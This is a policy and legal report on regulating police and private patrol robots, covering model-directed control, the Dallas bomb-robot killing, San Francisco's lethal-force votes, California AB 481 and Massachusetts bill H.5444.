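# Governing AI-directed patrol and security robots in public spaces

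## What patrol robots are and which rules apply to them

A patrol robot is a ground robot that moves through a place to watch it, deter offenses or speak to the people there. Police departments run some, and private firms rent out others by the hour or month to customers including shopping malls, hospitals, casinos, parking garages and city governments. The field is still small. In August 2026, 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reported at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Its reporters, from the nonprofit newsroom Proof News, relied on news articles and inquiries to contract holders, so the true numbers could be higher. Daxbot, a small Oregon maker, has 30 to 40 security robots at work in four states, according to its salesperson in Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*.

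Lawmakers, police departments and city buyers wrote most of the existing rules for robots controlled by a human driver or a fixed program. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce words or instructions in response to input, can now do part of that work. A rule that works well for a remote-controlled robot may work badly, or not at all, when a language model chooses what the robot says or does.

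### The machines

Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, has won more security robot contracts than any other maker in the Proof News count. Its main outdoor model, the K5, is a wheeled machine more than five feet tall that weighs 420 pounds and moves at up to 3 miles per hour. Knightscope's specification sheet lists four wide-angle cameras, a thermal camera, four microphones, a loudspeaker and strobe lights. The K5 navigates with six lidar units, which measure distance with laser light, and 13 sonar sensors. According to Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*, the designers put the cameras at about eye level to make faces easier to see, and the thermal camera can pick out a person in the dark or a recently driven car. The K5 carries no weapon, and Knightscope's chief executive calls arming it a "bright red line".

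Four-legged robots are better on stairs. The best known is Boston Dynamics' Spot, which is 1.1 meters long and weighs about 34 kilograms, according to the company's *Spot Specifications*. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use it, according to company data in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). With an arm attached, Spot can open doors and pick things up.

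Daxbot's robots are much smaller than the K5. They are about three feet tall, with wheels and a pair of animated digital eyes, and carry 360-degree cameras, microphones, infrared night vision and a spotlight. Daxbot now also sends robots along sidewalks for cities that want to check whether the pavement meets disability-access rules, so a pedestrian cannot tell from the type of robot whether it is patrolling or inspecting the sidewalk.

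Humanoid security robots are newer. Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD), a security technology company, took one to a trade show in 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD's autonomous security robots make their debut at ISC West 2025* (2025). The robot, HERO (Humanoid Enforcement and Response Officer), is a couple of feet shorter than an average person.

Bomb-disposal robots are the oldest type of police robot. Many US departments got theirs through the 1033 Program, which passes surplus military equipment to civil agencies, according to Robohub's *Over 1000 robots in use by US law enforcement*. Police also send them into buildings ahead of officers. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) owns two such tracked models, the 58-pound PackBot and the 25-pound Avatar, along with a Spot that it calls Digidog. The department's *Remote Controlled Robots* policy (2026) prohibits using any of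 the three for routine patrol, so they are not strictly patrol robots. This report covers them because the fiercest disputes over police robots began with robots like these. In 2016, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman with it.

These machines have many of the same sensors, but what happens to the images and sound varies. The NYPD's three robots have cameras, thermal imaging and two-way audio, and the department says it stores nothing they transmit and uses no facial recognition with them. The K5's control system records and stores video that the client can download as evidence. 404 Media reported that Daxbots in a Salem, Oregon, garage recorded license plate numbers, photographed cars in violation of the garage's rules and shared data with the police.

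### Who or what chooses the robot's words and movements

Legal scholars usually sort robots by autonomy. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, describe autonomy as a spectrum based on how far a robot can pursue a goal without human intervention. At one end, a person steers the robot remotely, though some robots help the driver, for instance by avoiding obstacles or managing the grip when picking something up. Under shared or supervisory control, an operator sends the robot to a spot, watches its progress and overrides it when necessary. At the other end, under executive control, the operator sets a broad goal, such as patrolling a site overnight, and the robot carries it out, sometimes with nobody watching.

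This spectrum measures how much people intervene while the robot works, but not where the robot's words and movements come from when nobody intervenes, so a second distinction is needed.

A human controls a teleoperated robot from a distance. With Digidog, for example, a trained officer at the scene steers the robot from a tablet with joysticks, keeps continuous control, and can talk through it with a barricaded suspect. The operator can also be much farther away. IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* describes four-legged security robots, run by a company called Undaunted, that let a remote operator speak directly to people.

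A scripted robot follows routes, triggers and recorded messages that people fixed in advance. The K5 on an ordinary night is close to this. It drives itself, steering around pedestrians and parked cars, plays recorded announcements and raises an alert when it detects a person in a restricted area. But clients set the patrol schedule, and people wrote the announcements before the robot went out. The K5 is therefore at the far end of the autonomy spectrum and still scripted, so readers of a sales brochure can infer little from the word "autonomous" about who chose a given sentence.

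A model-directed robot gets at least some of its speech, judgments or movements from a language model that generates them as the robot operates. Engineers at Texas A&M University have built a search-and-rescue robot dog that navigates using a multimodal language model, which handles images as well as text. The model interprets what the camera sees, and the robot uses that interpretation to plan its path, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Meet the AI Robot Dog Built to Save Lives*. RAD sells software called SARA, for Speaking Autonomous Responsive Agent. In a normal security center, human workers review the video that an alarm system flags, judge the scene, and then speak to the person or call someone. SARA automates that work, according to TMA's *RAD Launches SARA™, the AI-driven Speaking Autonomous Responsive Agent*, a notice that carries the company's own claims and no test results.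 RAD has built SARA into its patrol vehicle, ROAMEO. SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD Builds ROAMEO Presence With Third Order From Logistics Client* (2026) reported that a logistics company ordered its third ROAMEO in October 2026 to help guard a cosmetics manufacturer. Sales on this scale are modest. The trade body ASIS International has described security robots as generally limited to basic tasks such as following set routes and reporting anomalies.

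One robot can mix these methods. With the K5's text-to-speech function, a supervisor in a control room can type a sentence for the robot to speak between two recorded announcements. In Salem the robots patrolled on their own. When one detected a person, staff in another town began to watch live and judged whether the behavior was acceptable, according to City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). The warning available to them was a recording: "You are trespassing. Leave the premises immediately." If a language model replaced the staff, a passer-by would see the same robot and hear the same voice, so it makes more sense to ask how a particular act is directed than to give the whole machine one label.

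### Private, semipublic and public ground

Where a robot operates determines who makes many of its rules. Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews describe the layers of rules in *Make Room for Robots* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, summer 2026). Inside a private building, product safety regulation and liability law already cover most machines, much as they cover automated heating and locks. Moe and Andrews think robots there may need no new law.

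Semipublic space is open to everyone on conditions that an institution sets. A mall owner can close the doors or ask a visitor to leave, and a transit authority decides what is allowed on a subway platform. Most patrol robots work in these spaces because one owner can authorize them without asking anyone else. The owner's consent does not guarantee that the public will accept them. For example, the NYPD's trial of a K5 in the Times Square subway station was not renewed.

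A case in Tempe, Arizona, shows what the owner's power means for a visitor. Daxbots patrolled a business campus owned by a real estate developer, and Adam Pioth liked to visit and film them. Phoenix New Times (2025) reported in April that two police officers stopped him as he walked away, after someone accused him of damaging the robots and trespassing. He denied doing any damage. The officers told him not to return.

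Streets and sidewalks are public rights-of-way, where the city or state sets the rules through traffic law, permits, accessibility requirements and insurance mandates. These rules are old and numerous, but right-of-way law assumes that whoever is moving is a human or has a human operator. Nobody has settled how a robot should yield to a pedestrian. Pedestrians in Chicago have already started stepping aside for delivery robots, before any lawmaker has ruled on who should yield. Los Angeles set speed limits, weight caps and data-sharing duties for delivery robots, while Toronto banned them from sidewalks and bike lanes. A security robot that rolls from a lobby onto the pavement outside passes from one set of rules to the other.

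A city parking garage falls between these categories. It is semipublic, since drivers may enter on the city's terms, but its owner is a government, and the US Constitution limits governments in ways that it does not limit a mall. The robot may also belong to a private contractor, as it did in Salem, where the city paid Daxbot $12 an hour. In that case, the contract is another source of rules.

### Four legal questions, and rules written for people

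Disputes over patrol robots concern four legal questions. May the robot use force, which can range from detonating an explosive to pinning someone against a wall with its weight? What may it record, and who may keep or search the recordings? Who pays for injuries or other harm it causes? Who may buy or rent it, and on what terms?

When Isaacs and colleagues surveyed the regulation of police ground robots in 2023, they found "relatively little to speak of". Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* that most US police departments had no policies at all for robots and drones. One shortcut is to hold robots to the rules that already bind human officers, and Isaacs and colleagues work out when that makes sense.

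Some policing rules constrain officers and others empower them. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and they may not hold the person for too long. These constraints exist because arbitrary detention harms people, and it harms them just as much when a robot detains them. One power lets an officer who stops someone pat down the person's outer clothing for weapons in some circumstances, because the officer could get hurt. That reason mostly doesn't apply to a robot, whose operator is at a safe distance. By the same logic, shooting at a robot does not give police the justification for force that shooting at an officer would. Before applying a policing rule to robots, lawmakers should ask whether they want robots doing the job at all, whether a robot needs the latitude that officers get, and whether the harm that justified the rule is still present when a robot does the job.

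The argument is persuasive for teleoperated robots, where an officer still forms the suspicion, only remotely. It is harder to apply when no officer makes that judgment. Courts test reasonable suspicion by asking an officer what he or she saw and concluded. If the robot plays a recorded message, no officer saw the scene. A language model may have processed the scene, but it cannot testify, and an explanation it generates afterwards may not match how it arrived at the order. The Policing Project at New York University, where Isaacs works, addresses this by recommending that a human oversee a robot's interactions and be accountable for them, even when the robot moves by itself.

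### The garage at 2 a.m.

The differences are easier to follow in an invented incident, loosely modeled on Salem's garage. A city garage stays open all night to anyone who has paid. A man has paid for the night and fallen asleep against a wall near the stairs, which no rule forbids. At 2 a.m. a wheeled robot about as heavy as a K5 comes down the ramp, operating under a contract between the city and a private security firm. It films him, tells him through its loudspeaker, incorrectly, that he is trespassing, and orders him to leave. Then it stops between him and the stairs, which makes it hard for him to leave.

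A patrol robot could plausibly block someone's way. In *Dax Security Robots*, Daxbot advertises its robots with the words "Deter, Detect, Delay" and promises that, after staff have verified unwanted activity, the robots will delay offenders until backup arrives.

Suppose first that the robot is teleoperated. An employee of the security firm sees the man on a screen and takes him for a trespasser without checking the payment records. She speaks the order into a microphone and drives the robot to the foot of the stairs. She made the mistake, and a lawyer can ask her why and examine her training and shift length. Courts have long experience with employees who make bad decisions at work.

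Suppose instead that the robot is scripted. Months earlier, an engineer and a garage manager agreed that if the camera detected a person who stayed still for five minutes between midnight and 5 a.m., the robot would play the trespass recording and hold position nearby until the person moved off. The software applied this rule exactly as they wrote it. Nobody looked at this man or decided to block the stairs. The robot stopped there because the stairs happened to be near him. The fault lies in the rule, which didn't account for paying customers who fall asleep, and the robot will repeat the mistake with the next such customer. But anyone with access to the settings could have read the rule before the robot went on duty, tested it in an empty garage and corrected it for every robot at once.

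The model-directed version has no such trigger to read. The firm gives a language model a general instruction to keep the garage safe and ask people with no business there to leave, and a short list of movements to choose from, such as approach, hold position or return to base. The robot sends the model a camera image. The model returns a description of the scene ("man camping near stairwell"), a sentence for the loudspeaker and a movement from the list, which ordinary software turns into wheel movements. The image did not show that the man had paid, and the model guessed wrong. The next night, it might produce a question about whether the same man in the same spot needs help. Engineers can test such a system on thousands of scenes to learn how often it goes wrong, but they cannot read its sentences in advance.

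A human operator may still be supervising. Isaacs and colleagues cite scholars who expect one officer to oversee dozens of robots, and an operator watching that many could easily see the order only after the man has heard it. No one can reconstruct the event the next morning unless the firm kept the image, the instruction, the model's reply and the model version. A log designed for a scripted robot would show only that the loudspeaker was on at 2 a.m. and that the robot had stopped by the stairs.

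## Dallas and San Francisco: deadly force by police robot

### The bomb robot in Dallas

On the night of July 7, 2016, a 25-year-old Army reservist named Micah Johnson opened fire on officers at a downtown Dallas rally against police killings of Black men. He killed four city police officers and a transit officer, wounded several more, and retreated into an El Centro College building. Police negotiator Larry Gordon talked with him for four hours from 30 feet away, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*.

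David Brown, then the police chief, described the end of the standoff on CNN, Time reported. He said Johnson laughed at the negotiators, asked how many officers he had hit, and told them that he wanted to kill more and that there were bombs. Brown believed that Johnson could charge at any second and kill many officers before they stopped him, so he told his team to be creative and find a plan. They had one in less than 20 minutes, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023).

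The team taped about a pound of C-4 explosive to the back of a book and fastened it to a bomb-disposal robot, a remote-controlled Remotec Andros with a camera and a lifting arm. Some of them later said they had told Johnson the robot was bringing him a phone, iNFOnews reported. Two officers operated it, according to the Miami Herald. The robot placed the charge behind a wall next to Johnson, and the explosion killed him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. Brown said afterwards, "I approved it," and the robot's software made none of these decisions.

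When a reporter filed a public records request for any policy on using bomb-carrying robots against suspects, the Dallas Police Department replied that it had found none. Its use-of-force policy had three pages on pepper spray and pepper balls and four on Tasers, according to Gawker's *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It*. Officers presumably had only the general rules on deadly force to go by.

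The legal review was a criminal investigation, and most of it was secret. Dallas County prosecutors put police shootings before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. In January 2018 the prosecutors announced that the grand jury had declined to charge anyone, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). News organizations had asked for the autopsies, ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, but officials refused, citing the ongoing investigation, as CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported. A grand jury publishes no reasons when it declines to charge, so the review gave other departments no guidance on when they might use a robot this way. In 2023 the Dallas police told the Dallas Observer that the bomb robot remained an option under Texas law.

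### Whose view of the danger counts

American courts judge police force under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The rule for deadly force comes from *Tennessee v. Garner*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a Memphis officer who used deadly force to stop a fleeing, apparently unarmed suspect. Police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent the escape and the officer has probable cause (solid factual grounds) to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others.

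The Supreme Court set the general test for police use of force four years later in *Graham v. Connor* (FindLaw, 2024). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a convenience store because the line for orange juice was too long. Officer Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers handcuffed him, ignored a friend's explanation and threw Graham into a police car. His injuries included a broken foot. The Court told judges to assess force "from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene", without the benefit of hindsight. In a passage quoted by POLICE Magazine, it told them to weigh how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

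The officer's own state of mind does not matter. FLETC, the federal police training center, explains this with the same case. Connor may have honestly believed that Graham was a shoplifter, but a court asks whether a reasonable officer could have believed it, given the facts.

Some lower courts used to examine only the last moment before an officer used force. In 2016 an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the doorsill of the car as it began to move, and shot and killed him. The lower courts considered only the two seconds before the first shot, when the officer was clinging to the moving car, and ruled for the officer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). It held that courts must consider all the relevant circumstances known to the officer at the time, including earlier events, although the moment of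 the shot will often matter most. The Court did not decide what follows when an officer's own action, such as jumping onto the car, helps create the danger.

The reasonable officer is a hypothetical person, and the Supreme Court has given little guidance on applying the test. Chang (2022), in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer*, notes that critics find the standard vague, hard for courts to use and too deferential to police. Teleoperated robots make the test only slightly harder to apply.

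### What distance changes

After Dallas, Brookings pointed out that officers who use police robots still make the decisions, with a joystick, though one step removed from the scene. They still act on what they see and know, but they see the scene through a camera feed, and a lawyer can ask what was on the screen. Even Ezekiel Edwards, a lawyer who directed the criminal law reform project at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told Gawker that if officers may lawfully kill someone, it makes no sense to insist that they do it in person. Another expert, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, compared the robot to a sniper rifle.

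On this view, the legality of the Dallas killing depended on the threat Johnson posed, and the use of a robot made no difference. That seems right but incomplete, because a robot can change the threat. One of the usual justifications for deadly force is that the officer would otherwise die. An officer controlling a robot from a distance does not face that danger, so she can justify killing only by a danger to someone else.

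In Dallas, the officers holding the hallway were in danger. Brown's stated reason was that Johnson might charge them. A critic can reply that Johnson was cornered, away from the public, and that the officers could have moved back and waited. Joe Pappalardo, then editor of the Dallas Observer, rejected this argument because Johnson had talked of explosives and anyone near that part of the building was at risk. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the negotiation transcripts. The question the Supreme Court left open in the Barnes case may also apply. If police keep officers close to a gunman when they could withdraw, and then justify a robot killing by the danger to those officers, a court would have to decide whether the police had helped to create that danger.

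Distance also weakens the argument that police had to act quickly. Courts give officers latitude because they often have to make fast decisions in tense situations, but a commander with 20 minutes to plan and a robot to send in is under less pressure than an officer with a gun pointed at him. However, the robot's operator may know less about the situation. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law, told Fortune (2016) that using lethal robots in routine stops would reduce officers' awareness of the situation and make it easier to escalate.

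### California makes police ask first

The Dallas police improvised, and the public learned that a police robot could kill only after one had. California now requires its police departments to seek approval in advance for military equipment, under Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2021. The bill defines military equipment by a list that includes armored vehicles, flashbang grenades, large-caliber firearms and tear gas. The first item is "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", which means drones and ground robots. Equipment on the list counts even if it did not come from the military.

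The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) sets out what a police department has to do:

1. It makes an inventory of each type of equipment, with the quantity, capabilities, expected lifespan and cost.
2. It drafts a public policy covering authorized uses, legal rules, training, oversight and how people can complain.
3. It puts the policy to a vote of the elected governing body, which in San Francisco is the Board of Supervisors. The board may approve only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy will protect civil rights, that any purchase is cost-effective, and that the police have corrected any past misuse.
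4. It publishes a report every year on how it used the equipment, with complaints, violations and costs, and holds a public meeting within 30 days. The board then reviews its approval, and must change or end it for any type of equipment that has not complied with the law.

The police also need approval before they borrow or lease such equipment, or use what they already own in a new way.

AB 481 requires elected officials to take a position in public but, unlike the bills against armed robots in the next section, prohibits nothing. David Chiu, who wrote the law as a state legislator, said he had not considered lethal robots at the time (Har and Lauer, 2022, *Police can now legally use killer robots*). More than 500 police and sheriff's departments had to seek approval for their equipment, but by December 2022 only Oakland and San Francisco had publicly discussed lethal robots as part of the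 process. John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that monitors the law, said many approved policies were vague about armed robots and some departments might assume they had permission to use them.

### Oakland, then San Francisco

The Oakland police wanted to be able to arm robots with shotguns. After a public backlash, they chose pepper spray instead, which is much less likely to kill but is still a weapon for use against people.

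The San Francisco police department's first draft policy did not specify how officers could use its robots, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*. Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed that robots should never use force against any person. The department objected because it wanted to be able to send in a robot with an explosive charge, though it had no plans to give robots guns. A later draft allowed deadly force by robot when the risk of loss of life was imminent and "outweighs any other force option available", a phrase that is hard to make sense of.

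Supervisors replaced that phrase on November 29, 2022. Under the new text, officers first had to try other kinds of force or de-escalation and fail to subdue the threat, or evaluate those options and conclude they would fail. This condition is generous, since it lets police skip the alternatives if they judge them hopeless. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could give the order. The board passed the amended policy 8 to 3.

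San Francisco ordinances need two votes at separate meetings, and the second is normally a formality. In this case, the first vote drew criticism from well beyond the city. More than 100 people protested at City Hall the following Monday, according to the press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*. The release also mentions doubts about whether the vote had met the state's transparency requirements. One local group that had worked on police violence for six years told the board it had learned of the vote only a few days beforehand.

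Accounts of what happened next disagree. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), reported a unanimous vote to ban lethal robots, while the ACLU of Northern California gives the vote as 8–3. The ordinance's voting history and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show several votes.

| Date (2022) | What the supervisors voted on | Result |
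|---|---|---|
| November 29 | Pass the equipment ordinance, with deadly force by robot allowed | 8–3 |
| December 6 | Delete the November 29 wording | 6–5, then rescinded 11–0 |
| December 6 | Delete that wording and add a ban on deadly force by robot | 8–3 |
| December 6 | Pass the whole ordinance, now with the ban | 11–0 |
| December 13 | Final passage | 10–1 |

Both press accounts are therefore accurate, but they describe different votes. The ban itself was added by a vote of 8–3, and the unanimous vote was on an ordinance covering equipment from armored vehicles to beanbag rounds. The rescinded vote seems to have resulted from a drafting mistake. It would have removed the tighter conditions without adding a ban, apparently leaving the police department's original phrase in place.

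Five supervisors changed sides within the week: Connie Chan, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar, Peskin and Ahsha Safai. Mar told the meeting he did not think arming robots "will keep us safer", according to KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*. The board also sent a copy of the ordinance, cut down to the robot policy, to a committee so that it could return to the question later.

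### Last resort or easier killing

Chief William Scott presented the police's case in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). He argued that mass violence was becoming more common and that the city needed a way to save lives if it happened there. A robot would be a last resort. It could breach a building with an explosive charge, disorienting or incapacitating an armed person inside. The department conceded that such a charge could kill.

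Charles Key, a retired Baltimore police lieutenant who helped found that city's first SWAT team, made this argument more concretely when he spoke to Gawker about Dallas. A trained gunman behind cover in a defensible position will probably kill some of the officers who go in after him. If police may already shoot him, refusing them the robot does not protect him and may get officers killed. The argument is strong when officers really would have to go in.

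The situation used to justify lethal police robots almost never arises. San Francisco's police had acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017 and had never used one to deliver an explosive. According to the ACLU of Northern California, the department cited massacres such as the Las Vegas mass shooting, but under questioning it became clear that a lethal robot would not have been safe or effective there. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer that bombs can hurt bystanders and damage buildings, and that police often have better options.

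Opponents replied that distance makes killing easier. Edwards compared robots with Tasers, which police adopted as an alternative to shooting in mortal danger and now, in his view, use on people who are merely disobedient or slow to comply. Opponents added that the extra force would fall disproportionately on Black and Latinx people. According to the ACLU of Northern California, between 2013 and 2021 Black people were 9.7 times more likely than white people to be killed by San Francisco police, and Latinx people 4.3 times more likely. Opponents also objected that the board's safeguard, which named three officials who could authorize a killing, left the decision inside the police department.

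The disparity figures cover officers using ordinary weapons. They are a good reason to distrust giving the same officers a new way to use lethal force, but they cannot establish that robots would increase deaths. That claim is a prediction, and there is little evidence to test it against. Many people expected other departments to copy Dallas after 2016, but the tactic had not spread by 2023. Cost may be one reason, since two Dallas suburbs had paid between $160,000 and $280,000 for such machines. Experience so far gives little support to either the fear that killing by robot would become routine or the claim that police need it.

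### The policy in 2026

The ban that the San Francisco Police Department (2023) put into effect that January is still in its current *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Only assigned operators may use the robots, after a six-week course at the FBI's hazardous devices school, and the police must log each use. The department lists 17 robots, five of which don't work.

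The reporting duty has produced a little useful information. In 2025 officers used ThrowBots, small robots thrown into a building to look around, seven times in tactical operations and searches, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). There were no injuries or complaints. The department used its other robots only for training, and it did not plan to buy more unless the current ones broke.

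The ban covers only deadly force. Officers may still use robots in "criminal apprehensions", and the robot section has no rule on whether a robot may push someone or hold a door shut. Elsewhere the policy lists two devices that attach to a robot and use a shotgun shell to fire water from a steel tube. Bomb technicians use them to break open suspicious packages, but the policy puts them in a category of breaching tools whose authorized uses include encounters with barricaded suspects.

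Har and Lauer describe two incidents in Maine that show why it is difficult to separate breaching from deadly force. In 2018 police sent a robot with a small charge to knock down an outside wall of a house in Dixmont, and the roof collapsed. The man inside suffered two gunshot wounds after the explosion and survived. In 2020, during another standoff, police blew the door off a home and shot the suspect dead when he came out firing. In both cases police meant the explosive for the building. San Francisco's wording would be clearer if it also covered force likely to kill, whatever the officers intended.

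### The robot at the foot of the stairs

The robot in the garage example has no weapon and never touches the sleeping man. It wrongly tells him that he is trespassing, orders him out, and stops between him and the stairs. San Francisco's ban on deadly force would not apply. AB 481 probably wouldn't either, because it binds law enforcement agencies and the city hired a private firm. The constitutional limits on force apply only if a court treats the firm as acting for the government. The analysis below assumes that it does, or that the police run the robot themselves.

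A court would first ask whether there was a seizure. According to a footnote in the *Graham* opinion, a seizure happens when government actors restrain someone's liberty "by means of physical force or show of authority". The robot used no physical force. The loudspeaker was a show of authority, but it told the man to go, and he could perhaps have walked down the car ramp. His lawyer would answer that a 400-pound machine had accused him of an offense at 2 a.m. and then blocked the nearest exit. In *California v. Hodari D.* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a show of authority becomes a seizure only when the person submits to it. A court might well find a short seizure if the man stayed because he thought he could not get past the robot, but probably not if he left by the ramp.

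The answer would change if the robot touched the man. In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that applying physical force to a person's body with intent to restrain is a seizure even if the person gets away. SCOTUSblog explained that a mere touch can be enough. So it would be a seizure if the robot rolled against the man's legs to keep him off the stairs, but not if it bumped him by accident, since an earlier case listed in Midpage's *Torres v. Madrid* (2021) excludes accidental force.

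When a language model controls the robot, it is hard to decide what counts as an accident. Courts judge intent by what the conduct objectively shows, according to The Federal Docket's *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), and this helps the man, because nobody has to work out whether a language model can intend anything. A robot that keeps moving to stay between him and the stairs appears to be restraining him. The city could still argue that the model chose "hold position" for some other reason and blocked the stairs by chance. That argument would be easy to check for the scripted robot, because its written rule was to wait near the person until he left, and the rule was meant to make him leave, but the model's reason is not written down anywhere. A court might look instead at the list of permitted movements, since a firm that lets a model hold position next to people can foresee that it will sometimes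 block their way.

If the court did find a seizure, it would have to judge the seizure from the perspective of a reasonable officer who knew what the officer knew. No one here clearly fits that role. The model processed the image but is not an officer. The employee supervising the robot may not have looked at her screen until after the robot spoke, and the people who instructed the model to keep the garage safe had never heard of this man.

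Existing law offers a partial solution. Because the real officer's beliefs don't matter, a court could imagine an officer with the robot's information and ask whether that officer could reasonably have believed the man was trespassing. Here the city would probably lose, since a reasonable officer would have checked the payment records or asked him. This method works only if the firm kept the image and the data. The court would also have to decide which information counts as the robot's, since a networked robot may have access to every payment made that night, while the model received a single picture.

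Timing is an even harder problem, because the worst mistake may have been a careless instruction given months before anyone fell asleep in the garage. Barnes lets judges consider earlier events, but mainly for how they would have shaped an officer's understanding of later ones. The justices declined to decide whether police are responsible for a danger they created themselves. Courts also give latitude to frightened people making quick decisions, which has no obvious place in judging software.

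Flat prohibitions avoid most of this. The ACLU of South Dakota recommends that robots carry no weapons for use against people and use no force of any kind on them, including "pushing, nudging, or pressing". Anyone can apply that rule without identifying an officer whose perception counts, though it would need a few more words to cover a robot that only blocks someone's way. San Francisco's ban on deadly force has the same advantage, which the wording that the board approved and then dropped lacked because it relied on officers to conclude that nothing else would work. If a commander reached that conclusion from a model's description of a room he could not see, he would be giving the order, but the judgment behind it would come largely from the software.

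Under AB 481, police need a new vote by their governing body to use existing equipment "in a manner, or by a person not previously approved", so a department that put a language model in control of its joystick-operated robots would probably need approval again. The law may not cover a new patrol robot that drives itself, because it lists machines that are "remotely piloted". A governing body can close this gap without waiting for the legislature, because the last item on the list lets it add any other equipment it thinks needs oversight.

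## Massachusetts and Atlanta: laws against armed robots

California's equipment law requires police to seek permission before using an armed robot. A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, would make it a crime for almost anyone to own one, with a few narrow exceptions for the police. The state House passed it 155 to 1 on May 20, 2026, but the Senate has not voted. According to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), no other state has taken a similar bill further, and others are likely to copy it if it becomes law.

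### What H.5444 prohibits

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) defines a "robotic device" as a machine that can move, navigate or fly and "operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor", on commands, in response to sensor data, or both. The definition covers drones and other robots, whether they are teleoperated, scripted or directed by a model, since a language model that receives a camera image and returns a movement is responding to sensor data. California's phrase "remotely piloted" may not cover a robot that drives itself.

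A weapon is any device designed to kill, incapacitate or injure a person, or to threaten to do so. Examples include firearms, explosives, chemical irritants and projectiles that hurt by impact. Tasers are not listed, but they count because they are designed to incapacitate. A K5 could injure someone by rolling into them, but it is not designed to, so its weight does not make it an armed robot.

The bill bans knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot that carries a weapon. The sentence for a first offense ranges from 18 months in a county jail to five years in state prison, and a judge may not suspend it or grant probation before the offender has served 18 months. The sentence for a fourth offense is 10 to 15 years.

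A separate ban covers every robot, armed or not. Nobody may knowingly use one to threaten to commit a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain or try to restrain someone. The ban applies to private guards and to people acting "under color of law", meaning with government authority. A first offense carries up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. This ban matters more for patrol robots because hardly any of them carry weapons. It does not mention hitting or pushing people, so a prosecutor would have to use ordinary assault law to charge someone who deliberately rammed a pedestrian with an unarmed robot.

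Individuals can sue for damages or a court order over a violation, and those who win recover their legal fees. Without fee recovery, few lawyers would take such cases, because someone wrongly ordered about by a robot usually loses little money.

None of the bill applies to the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard, or defense companies working under a Defense Department contract or a waiver from the state attorney general. The attorney general can also grant waivers for education, for entertainment, and for testing technology that detects or prevents the arming of robots.

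### What police could still do

Police may possess or operate an armed robot to dispose of explosives, and "for the destruction of property" when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also do so for related testing and training. The training clause mistakenly refers to itself and to property destruction, leaving out bomb disposal, which the drafters surely meant to include. Every version since January 2025 has contained this mistake. The exception also fails to let companies sell these robots to police, unless a defense company obtains a waiver.

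Under the bill, police facing an imminent threat may use a weaponized robot only to destroy property. Athol Daily News (2026) described a broader exception, reporting that police could still use weaponized robots for bomb disposal or "imminent threats", and Mintz described it in much the same way. Sending a robot to kill a gunman, as Dallas police did, would be a crime under the bill. A defense lawyer might argue that the Dallas team was destroying the wall between the charge and Micah Johnson, but the team's aim was to kill him. The police in Dixmont, Maine, who used a robot to blow in the wall of a house with a man inside, would have a much better claim to the exception. So the bill does not settle what happens when police aim at a building and hurt the person in it.

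H.5444 also requires police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, or using it for surveillance or location tracking, wherever an officer would need one. Each agency must report its robot uses every quarter, including the date, the target, the purpose and whether it had a warrant, and the state's public safety office would publish the reports once a year. But both duties cover only a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon or disrupter technology", a limit that press accounts have also missed. The bill does not define a disrupter, which is a tool that bomb squads use to break open suspicious packages. Neither duty covers an unarmed patrol robot, so a police department could use one to film everyone passing through a train station for a year without having to report it.

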